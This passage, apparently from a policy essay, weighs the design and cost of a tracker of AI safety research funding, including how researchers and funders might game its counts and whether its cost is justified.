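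The Illinois law may discourage outright lies. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear whether the prohibition would cover an inflated safety budget.

Researchers can raise a count of papers by splitting one study into three. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors doesn't solve this, because three papers still add up to three times the credit of one. The tracker could group papers that report the same experiment and count each group once. Someone would have to read the papers to do this, and should allow for long studies that are published in parts for good reasons.

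Funders may also choose projects for their scores. For example, if the tracker gives high grades to experiments on frontier models, funders may stop paying for theoretical work that could never earn one. Each year the panel could ask researchers to name important work that the grades miss, and then check whether its funding has fallen. Leaving out an overall score would also help, because a funder could not improve its ranking by dropping one type of research for another.

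The 2026 index has an indicator that credits companies for taking part in its survey, but three of the companies that took part named their safety teams without giving staff numbers. A tracker should instead give credit for each usable figure a company provides.

### Is a tracker worth its cost?

The Gates Foundation's grant to the organisation behind G-FINDER is about $1.9 million a year, and auditing AI companies could cost more. A single funder already supplies most of the known philanthropic money for AI safety, and its staff can call other funders to ask what they support. The tracker's main contribution would therefore be figures for developers' own spending, which companies may refuse to give. Nobody has shown that tracking changed how money was spent on health research. An incomplete total might also do harm if readers mistook it for the whole field's spending.

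A tracker would need to redirect only a small share of funding to pay for itself. At $2 million a year, it would cost about 0.35% of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025. It would cover that cost if it led funders to move $20 million to projects 10% more valuable than those they would otherwise have funded. A shared record would also help newer funders, who may not know whom to call.

That reply depends on somebody changing a decision because of the tracker, so it is convincing for a small tracker but weaker for one with expensive audits. The builders could start with public grants and a review of the evidence on a few neglected topics, then add the company form in the second year. Every year they should ask funders which decisions the tracker changed and what they would have done without it. If after three years most large developers still refused to report and no funder could name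 such a decision, the builders should close the tracker and spend the money on research.
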